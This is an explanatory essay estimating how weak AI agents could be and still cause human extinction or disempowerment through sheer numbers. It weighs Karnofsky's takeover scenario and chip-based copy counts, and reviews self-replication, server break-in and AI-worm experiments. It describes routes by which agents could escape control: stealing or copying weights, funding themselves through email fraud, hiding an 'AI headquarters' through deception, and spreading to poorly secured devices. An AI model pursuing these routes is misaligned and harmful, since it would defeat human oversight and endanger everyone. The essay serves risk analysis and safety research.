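# How little intelligence an AI would need to cause human extinction through numbers and resources

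## The question and how to measure the answer

Human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems cause the death of every human being, either on their own initiative or when used by people. Most accounts of it assume a system far more intelligent than any person. The example in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) is typical. It comes from a piece of fiction whose plot depends on a single superintelligent AI that makes bioweapons, builds drones and kills everyone.

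Software is easy to copy, so an AI that any competent adult could outwit might still run as a million copies at once, and those copies might acquire money, computers, machines, and even weapons. Could enough of these weak AIs, with enough resources, kill everyone? If so, how weak could each one be?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI as a danger to humanity, joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. The joke, which was circulating online by 2015, contains an early form of the second question. It parodies Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles every couple of years, and it is about people who need less intelligence of their own as their tools improve. It leaves out materials, which are often harder to get than know-how, and the people who would try to stop the attempt,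 who would also have better tools. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has since argued that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Some in the debate add that the weakest AI able to do this would probably get the first chance.

### Four outcomes

"Destroying the world" can mean several things, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another. Four outcomes need separate names:

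- Disruption is damage that societies absorb and repair, such as a week without card payments or a regional blackout.
- A catastrophe kills people on an enormous scale or brings down civilisation, but leaves survivors.
- Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not anyone dies.
- Extinction is the death of every human.

An AI capable of causing one of these outcomes may be far from capable of causing another. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) treats them as separate premises. One is that AI systems with faulty objectives seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The next is that the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is roughly 1% of annual world output, so the second premise requires far more than the first. A last premise is that this loss of power amounts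 to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith estimated the probability that all the premises hold by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. Billions of people could still be alive after such a catastrophe, so these figures are not estimates of the probability of extinction.

Predicting extinction requires a stronger case than predicting a lesser catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster does not by itself kill everyone, because people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances and some of them adapt. Even a disease that killed 99 in every 100 people would leave about 80 million alive. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation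 would all fail.

An AI might also stop working before it had killed everyone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records one speaker's argument that AI depends on infrastructure that humans keep running, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out with it and some humans would outlive it. This argument is strong against any campaign that needs working computers to the end, but weaker against a weapon that keeps killing after the computers have stopped, such as a disease.

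Disempowerment does not fit neatly between catastrophe and extinction, because it can begin without violence or any acute disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route in which people delegate more and more decisions to AI until they have no realistic way to take them back. An AI might only have to be useful for this to happen, so quite weak systems might end up in charge even if they could not kill everyone.

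### Agents, copies and groups

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take many actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. The trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the file can run many instances of the model, called copies, so a thief would need to steal the weights only once. Inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it, limits how many copies can run at once.

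Individual capability is what one copy can do reliably on its own. Collective capability is what a group of copies can do together, including by dividing the work and checking one another's results. The two can differ greatly, as they do among people, who need large groups to build an airliner. Carlsmith notes that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, and that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. This gives some support to the idea that weak members can make a strong group. But Carlsmith also observes that organisations outperform individuals mainly on tasks that split into parallel pieces, and that their members' abilities still limit what they can do.

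Some of the literature allows for numbers to make up for limited individual ability. Carlsmith argues that humans could permanently lose power if the agents are capable enough "and/or" if enough separate failures occur, although the systems must still outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as military strategy or scientific research. Sienicki and Sienicki set a lower bar, arguing that more limited systems can be hard to control once people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions. But being hard to control does not make systems capable of killing everyone, and neither work quantifies how limited a system could be.

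### Measuring weakness

IQ, the obvious unit, is a poor measure of how much intelligence an AI would need. It works for people because those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, so one number predicts a good deal. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) stresses that *g*, the statistical factor behind IQ, comes entirely from differences among humans, which are small compared with the abilities they share. The score therefore leaves out nearly everything that makes a person competent. We can assume that a person who solves the puzzles in an IQ test could also run an errand or notice when a plan has gone wrong, but an AI model's skills are too uneven for that assumption, so a model and a person with the same score might have little else in common.

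Carlsmith answers this sort of complaint by noting that houses also differ in many ways, yet a mansion can still be better than a shack. That is fair at the extremes, but it helps little with the agents in question here, which are better than people at some things and worse at others.

A more usable measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page on which this AI-testing organisation publishes its results, defines it as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve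 to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is one half.

Time horizons have grown quickly. A review of the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3, both from early 2025. GPT-5, released later that year, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. *METR Time Horizons* puts annual growth at about threefold before 2024 and about tenfold since.

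METR's task set has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take a person eight hours or more, and the latest models fail few of them. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of August 2026 it had added no newer model, though later ones are stronger. On a separate test that allows no written reasoning, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The current value for the best models is therefore "more than 16 hours", by an unknown margin, and a contributor to *You're gonna need a bigger boat* thought it plausible that METR will be unable to tell whether next year's models exceed 200 hours. This limit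 matters less for a question about weak agents, because their time horizons fall between seconds and a long working day, where the measure works well.

The measure has other, more important limits. A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can run unattended, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The tasks are self-contained, have success criteria that a computer can check, and suit a newcomer with no background knowledge of the project, so the horizon is not equivalent to 16 hours of an experienced employee's work. Agents do worse on messier work. METR found similar growth in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a one-day horizon in programming may have a horizon of minutes in another field, and causing human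 extinction would presumably involve several fields besides programming.

If β is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on four-hour tasks, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about ten minutes. (These figures are illustrative; METR publishes 80% horizons but has too few suitable tasks to measure 99% horizons.) A long plan that cannot recover from a failed step needs a success rate closer to 99% on each step, since a hundred steps that each have a 99% chance of success have only a 37% chance of all succeeding.

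Repeated attempts help less than "half the time" suggests. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies of GPT-5 would lead to success on the tasks with mixed results, but ten thousand copies making the same attempt would presumably still have failed the tasks it always failed.

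### The capability threshold

Let c be the capability of each agent, N the number of agents, R the resources they command (inference compute, money, machines, weapons) and D the opposition they face (people, defences and rival AI systems). The capability threshold, c\*(N, R, D), is the lowest c at which N agents with resources R could bring about a given outcome against opposition D.

Each outcome has its own threshold. The threshold for extinction is at least as high as those for catastrophe and disempowerment, because killing everyone includes killing a great many people and leaves no humans in control of anything. Either of those two could have the lower threshold. All three thresholds concern only what an AI would be able to do. Yudkowsky warned against jumping from what a powerful AI would be able to do to what it will do without an account of its motives. Treating c as a single number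 is a simplification, because the skills are so uneven.

An invented example shows how the function behaves. An archive holds 10,000 folders, one of which contains a stolen will. Some agents break in to find it. Each can check one folder a minute, and the guards arrive in an hour. A single agent has time for only 60 folders, so it must be clever enough to work out from the catalogue which 60 to try. Ten agents can check 600, so they can rely on a much cruder guess. With 167 agents, they can check every folder and don't need to guess. In general, N agents can check N × r × T folders, where r is the number each agent checks per minute and T is the number of minutes before the guards arrive.

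Resources increase r. If each agent has a scanner that reads ten folders a minute, 17 agents can do the work of 167 without scanners. Opposition shortens T. If the guards arrive after six minutes, 167 agents without scanners get through only about 1,000 folders, and cleverness matters again. These figures assume that the agents divide the shelves among themselves. If they all start at the first folder and work through in the same order, they cover no more folders than one agent would.

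Now suppose the will is in Latin and none of the agents reads Latin. A million of them will search the archive in seconds, but the one that picks up the will won't recognize it. The task therefore has a floor, a level of c below which no N is enough. The agents might still find the will if they have the resources to pay someone who reads Latin.

METR makes a related distinction when deciding what counts as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could divide them up. Debugging a complicated system is harder to divide, because each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Adding workers readily lowers the intelligence needed for the first kind of work but may hardly lower it for the second. A plan usually includes both kinds, and it requires at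 least as much intelligence as its most demanding essential step. How far numbers could replace intelligence in causing human extinction depends on whether doing so involves an essential step of the second kind, and on how much skill that step demands.

The archive example also changes one quantity at a time, but in practice the quantities rarely change separately. Money can rent computers to run more copies, so a larger R can increase N. A million agents are harder to overlook than ten, so a larger N may also increase D.

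## How many copies could run, and whether human-level ones would be enough

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. He accepts that a superintelligent AI might win with weapons or manipulation that no human would think of, but he argues that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. AIs with roughly human abilities would be enough if they came to outnumber people and control more resources. The argument has five steps:

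1. Someone trains an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Karnofsky supposes that this happens around 2036.
2. Training the AI takes far more computing than running it, so the developer can use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year.
3. The copies earn money to buy or rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each computer. Their population reaches billions.
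4. Some of them obtain property and servers that people cannot shut down, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies might rent the servers for them, or the AIs might fake the appearance of normal work on a company's own machines.
5. From this base they build weapons and robots, or take control of other people's computers, until they can overpower everyone else.

Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. He uses "defeat" to mean that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", which covers both disempowerment and extinction. He mentions biological weapons but does not work out how any weapon would reach the last survivors. Even if all five steps hold, they show only that AIs could take control, and showing that they could cause extinction would need a further argument.

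He compares the AIs to a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as humanity, who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People on Earth would feel threatened even if each attacker were only as clever as a good engineer.

### Which steps need competent individuals

The second step is arithmetic, and it works however intelligent the model is. The third step requires more ability, because Karnofsky supposes that each copy might have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. Those skills are well above average human ability, and numbers are a poor substitute for them in some of these jobs. For example, a million mediocre traders would mostly lose money to good ones.

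Setting up a headquarters takes a different kind of competence, because the AIs must deceive people for a long time without a serious slip. A large population may make this harder. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance per year of giving the plan away, a hundred copies would probably keep it secret for thousands of years, but 300 million would give it away about 300 times in the first year. Karnofsky expects some such incidents and doubts that they would make the world stop using AI. He compares the AIs to rebels who mostly avoid doomed, isolated attacks until they see a chance to win together. But nearly every copy would need the skill to wait like this.

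Having many copies helps most with breaking into computers, because the search for security holes in software is easy to divide among them. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might seize control of human weapons if they greatly outnumbered the people working on cybersecurity. He also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few AIs. One AI might then break into enough servers to copy itself and start earning money, but it would have to be skilled enough to break in without the help of other copies.

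So Karnofsky gives a reason to think that large numbers of AIs could make up for a lack of superintelligence, but much less reason to think they could make up for a lack of ordinary competence, because he assumes that competence in the first step of his argument and relies on it in most of the others.

Today's best models do not clearly meet that first condition, despite their feats in mathematics. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that models manage much shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmarks suggest. Still, they are already useful. Anthropic calculates that Claude leads 26% of the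 company's AI research and development and contributes to more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

### Karnofsky's population estimate

The estimate in the second step comes from a short formula:

copies = training compute / (compute per copy per second × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations to train the model and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so

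copies = 10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million.

He rounds this to 300 million, which is more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve members of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The formula gives an amount of work in copy-years, so the developer could instead run 3.8 billion copies for a month, given enough chips.

Both inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky's notes show that he assumed a copy needs a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate, and that the training run is ten times larger than her central estimate of what anyone could afford in 2036. Each choice multiplies the population by ten. With her central figures of 10^15 for running a copy and 10^29 for training, the formula gives about 3 million copies.

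Karnofsky says that her central assumptions, taken together, would give more copies than his. This is consistent with their placing human-level AI later, after a larger training run. But it means that the estimate of hundreds of millions of copies depends on an enormous training run. At 2021 prices, 10^30 operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output.

Actual training runs are far smaller. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. If the formula uses 10^26 operations and the compute needed to run each copy stays the same, the population drops to about 32,000. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations,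 which gives about 160,000 copies.

The computation needed to run each copy is harder to check, because the leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for each parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 50 tokens a second would therefore need 10^13 operations per second, a tenth of Karnofsky's figure of 10^14. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that his figure is not absurdly low.

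### Counting chips instead

The installed stock of AI chips is a better basis for the estimate than the computing used in training, because the chips limit how many copies can run at once. If a developer learned to train the same model with half the computing, the training formula would give half as many copies, even though the number of chips had not changed.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. These operations are a low-precision form of arithmetic that AI developers now use widely. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 of them per second, which in theory is enough to run 20 copies if each needs as much computing power as Karnofsky estimates.

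By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were operating, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At 20 copies each, those 16 million could run 320 million copies, which happens to match Karnofsky's figure. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025, running at full capacity for a year, would have performed about 10^30 operations, which is what he assumed for one training run. So in principle the world already had enough chips to run his population of AIs, though no single company had close to enough.

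Chips run well below their peak rates when serving agents. As an agent works on a long task, the chip must keep a growing record of what the agent has read and done in memory, and read it again for every new token. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. The resulting index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each agent already has 262,000 tokens in memory (iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). In a test with the Kimi K3 model, Nvidia's GB300 chip delivered about half the output predicted by the index.

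The table assumes that each copy needs 10^14 operations per second and that chips run at only a tenth of their peak, so each H100-equivalent can run two copies. OpenAI's chip count comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Basis | Computing available | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumed training run | 10^30 operations | 320 million for a year |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 operations | under 32,000 for a year |
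| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 operations | 160,000 for a year |
| OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.7 million H100-equivalents | 3.5 million at a tenth of peak, 35 million at peak |
| All operating AI chips, end of 2025 | 16 million H100-equivalents | 32 million at a tenth of peak, 320 million at peak |

With present figures, OpenAI's chips alone could run at least a hundred times as many copies as the formula gives for a typical Claude model, and all the world's operating chips could run at least a thousand times as many. The gap is large even for one company because a final training run now uses only a small part of a leading developer's computing. At a third of their peak rate, OpenAI's chips could perform 10^26 operations in about a day. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving users and research in 2025, and that most of its research computing in 2024 went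 to experiments.

Epoch's chip counts are uncertain by a factor of about two, which matters much less than the uncertainty about efficiency and how much computing power each copy needs. Copies also work day and night, so 32 million of them would put in as many hours as 140 million full-time employees, even if they worked no faster than people.

The whole stock of chips was never available to one model. The five leading developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and thousands of other owners had the rest. A single model could occupy most of the world's chips only if their owners chose to run it or it took them without permission. New copies would also have to outbid or displace existing work, because the chips are already busy. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce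 them.

Electricity use makes a large population of copies hard to hide. OpenAI's chips drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If each H100-equivalent runs two copies, a copy needs roughly half a kilowatt. Ten thousand copies would need about 5 megawatts, which an ordinary-looking industrial site could use. Three million would need as much power as more than a million American homes, and 300 million would need about a third of the electricity the United States uses. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might keep a huge population in a small space, perhaps underground. With present hardware, that seems plausible for thousands of copies but not for hundreds of millions.

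Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* in August 2026 that Epoch expected the stock of AI chips to double about every nine months and reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. If each chip only matched an H100 and ran two copies, the total would be 400 million, above Karnofsky's figure and eight years before his date. The stock's capacity for running agents has grown even faster than its combined peak speed because the newest chips are especially good at this kind of work. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit computing speed rose 2.6-fold.

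### Falling prices

Better software and smaller models also let the same chips run more copies of an AI with a given ability. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes how they found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, counting all the tokens the model used as well as the price per token. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of doctoral-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, about 725 times less.

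The cost of a given level of AI performance falls more slowly as time passes. It falls by 66% per quarter when a model first reaches that level, but by only 32% per quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Over a year, the first rate would make that performance about 75 times cheaper and the second about five times cheaper. The slower rate probably applies to weak agents, since their abilities are by definition ones that the best models passed some time ago.

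Prices also fall for reasons that don't make room for more copies. A company with a new ability can charge extra until competitors catch up, and developers sometimes train models specifically for well-known tests. Cheaper chips also account for some of the fall. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% per year since 2023. Without that improvement, the fivefold decline in price would be about threefold. If the rest all came from efficiency, the number of agents matching an older model that the same chips could run would triple each year. Since the chip stock's total speed grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, the number that could run on the whole stock would have grown about eightfold. That is probably too high, because some of the threefold gain must come from shrinking profits.

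### Would the copies be as useful as the count suggests?

Karnofsky's ratio of training to running costs could shrink. Developers have improved recent models partly by training them to reason at length before answering, which shifts spending from training to use. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this is the main way reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, makes models better. If he is right, the improvement requires extra spending on every task. A smaller ratio would undermine an estimate that starts from the training run. The number of chips would stay the same, but the change would affect how much a population of copies could get done.

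If a model needs a hundred times as many tokens to reach human level on some task, each copy takes a hundred times longer to finish. The same number of copies can still run, because each uses as many operations per second as before. If the model instead needs a hundred parallel attempts to get one good answer, 32 million copies do the work of 320,000.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied to Ord with results from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Newer models were reaching the same scores with much less reasoning, and costs at a fixed level of performance were falling five- to tenfold per year, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). The two positions are compatible. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk, describes models that do better the more anyone spends on running them, while any given level of performance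 rapidly gets cheaper. Ord's point matters most for the first human-level AI, which would probably need long reasoning and so get through less work than Karnofsky's count suggests. It matters less for agents well below the best, because developers have had time to make their abilities cheap.

Critics of the 2036 scenario have also doubted that anyone could use hundreds of millions of new workers who all arrived within a year. A manager at a trading firm who suddenly gained a million staff would have to write their job descriptions and build a hierarchy before they did anything useful. A thousand office workers are harder to direct than a thousand mining robots, because they have to do things in the right order and avoid getting in one another's way. Much valuable work also depends on physical steps, such as trials for a new medicine or prototypes for a new machine, which extra researchers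 speed up only a little. Meanwhile, the first developer's lead might last only six months to two years.

Governments that saw a rival's human-level AI as a threat to their survival might put their own copies to work on weapons, surveillance and the seizure of resources, rather than on the research and trading Karnofsky imagines. That could make the fourth step easier. A state that feared sabotage might build a hardened research site with its own power supply and isolated staff, and AIs that gained control of the site could use it as their headquarters.

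The difficulty of managing so many copies is probably temporary. Companies would have years of practice with weaker models before human-level ones arrived, and more capable AIs could supervise the rest. Infobae reports that Anthropic has had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform. Automated monitors reviewed more than a billion of the agents' decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Organising 300 million agents would be much harder, though, and people chose these agents' projects.

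A takeover might need far fewer than 300 million copies. Even critics who doubt that so many could find useful work have found Karnofsky's conclusion plausible without that many. But with fewer copies, the plan would depend more on how capable each one is.

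## How agents could gain computers and money on their own

Every AI chip has an owner, so agents that acted against people's wishes would have to rent, steal or borrow the chips they ran on, and keep them once people noticed. An agent capable of autonomous replication can make working copies of itself on other machines and keep them running without human help. It could start from one computer, and the number of copies would then depend on how fast they spread and how fast people removed them.

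METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes how this might happen. It begins when a model spreads beyond its developer's control because the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or the model copies them out itself. Some copies end up running as agents that no human controls. To grow, they need computers, which they can take over or pay for with money they earn or steal. For example, they could make money through business email compromise, a fraud in which the criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. Agents that captured 5% of that market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR saw no decisive barrier to the agents growing into a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. To persist, they would spread over many concealed groups of computers, so that the authorities couldn't shut them all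 down together. In the last stage, once the population is large and hard to remove, the agents cause large-scale harm.

METR nevertheless ranked this threat below others, and there is a good argument for doing so. By the time a dangerous model is loose, criminals and hostile governments can run it too, and they already have money, property and accomplices. A population of rogue agents might therefore add little to the harm these groups do. Leading developers have also given the threat lower priority. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic no longer counts autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a category that cannot delay a release.

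Replication still matters to how weak a dangerous AI could be, because it could let AIs reach large numbers without anyone choosing to run them. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a scenario with about 100,000 rogue agents running by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. Of these, 70% are trying to earn an income and only 3% have destructive aims. The forecast was too early, since two Anthropic researchers quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* wrote in October 2026 that a full rogue replicator did not yet exist.

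### How weak a self-copying agent can be

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an early set of tests, RepliBench, in April 2025. It tests how well a model can obtain resources, get hold of a model's weights, install them on other computers and keep them running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in only 7% of them would score just over 50%. This standard is low for a single agent but fair for a population of agents that loses little when an attempt fails.

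RepliBench scored the skills separately and did not test whether a model could combine them. AISI later reported that success on its replication tasks had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes these tasks as simplified, and AISI saw no model spontaneously try to copy itself.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole sequence except the break-in. They built 32 agents on different models, gave each one access to a target machine and told it to copy itself there. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The smallest model that succeeded had 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% at 123 billion parameters.

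The results also suggest that self-copying may require a minimum level of ability, since only models with an average score above 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, ever copied themselves. But ten attempts are too few to distinguish a model that can't do the task from one that succeeds once in a hundred tries, and that rate could be enough for a large population of agents.

Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research added the break-in. They told each agent to take over a web server, copy a model and the software that turns it into an agent onto the server, and get the copy running. The Qwen models in the table are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, and they copied themselves. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model. The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused.

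| Model | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |

Claude Opus 4 took over the server every time but almost never managed to leave a working copy on it. It struggled with the long, dull job of moving a very large file and getting unfamiliar software to run. Most of the open-weight models' failed runs ended earlier, before the agent had broken in or before it had started the second agent that was meant to do the copying. When the second agent started but failed, Air and colleagues mostly blame transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room to store what they had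 done, which they don't regard as limits of capability. These problems would still limit an agent working alone, although better supporting software could remove them.

In another test, the 27-billion-parameter model started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

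The researchers had made several steps easy. Each server had one planted flaw and no defences, and it stored the login details the agent needed. The agents knew which server to attack, and the server already had a chip powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, said of the work, "They are testing in environments that are like soft jelly in many cases." An expert cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that copying a full model moves an enormous amount of data, which a company that monitors its network would probably notice.

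### Persistence in place of skill

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks rely on. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a new attack for each machine. The model dates from 2025 and fits on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. They released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 of the machines, or 62%.

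Individual attacks often failed, but the worm still spread because its copies retried difficult machines until an attack worked. This is good experimental evidence that numbers and persistence can make up for unreliable individuals. However, the conditions favoured persistence. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, so a copy that kept trying always had something to find, and no defender was responding to the failures. On a guarded network, each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

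Much of the worm's competence also came from software that the researchers had written around the model. Small models lack many technical details and are bad at keeping track of what they have tried, so the software supplied the facts, kept notes and made the model abandon plans that weren't working. A weak model was enough because skilled people had already solved part of the problem. The software counts as a resource in the sense of R, and it lowers the individual capability required. Someone has to build it only once, and copying it along with the agent then takes almost no effort.

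The worm could also use information that was not in the model's training data. It read published warnings about three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended, then exploited those flaws.

### Spreading to televisions and ovens

Most computers on the internet can't run a large model. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman reported Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices of the sort found in many homes, such as off-brand Android TV boxes and smart ovens. These devices are numerous and often badly protected.

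The experiments covered separate parts of the problem. In one, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. In another, the model Gemma4-26B-A4B ran split across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, the model would need about half an hour to write a page.

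To test the whole sequence, the researchers set up eight simulated Android devices and left a way into each one open. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread a much smaller model to all eight in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server, because it has 744 billion parameters and could not fit on a TV box. No other open-weight model they tested finished the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* also notes that the test left out some security steps.

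In Palisade's test, a model with 27 billion parameters did copy itself unaided, but the targets were servers with powerful chips, where the standard software works. At present, a model small enough for cheap devices isn't reliable enough to spread across them. Zhou and Freeman projected that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would reach GLM-5.2's level on this task by the end of 2026, and that small replicators might follow soon after.

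These tests suggest that an AI needs fairly little skill to copy itself. A model that fits on one data-centre chip can copy itself onto poorly secured machines, and the best models of 2026 are far more capable. It is much less certain how well such a model would do against defended machines, because none of the experiments included an active defender.

### Copying the agent without the model

An agent can also multiply without copying any weights. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program released around the start of 2026, turns a commercial model into a long-running personal agent. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished from the others by a few text files that describe its character, aims and history. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) puts their size at about 50 kilobytes, whereas the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. To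 reproduce, the agent rents a server, installs the free software, copies its files across and starts the new agent. Current models can easily do all this, and some companies offer suitable servers for free.

The copy consists only of text files, so it has to send every request to a model that someone else operates. The hosting company can stop it by closing the server, the model's provider by refusing the requests, and a payment company by freezing its money. An agent that switched to an open-weight model on computers outside any company's control would be much harder to shut down, but it would then need enough computing power to run the model itself.

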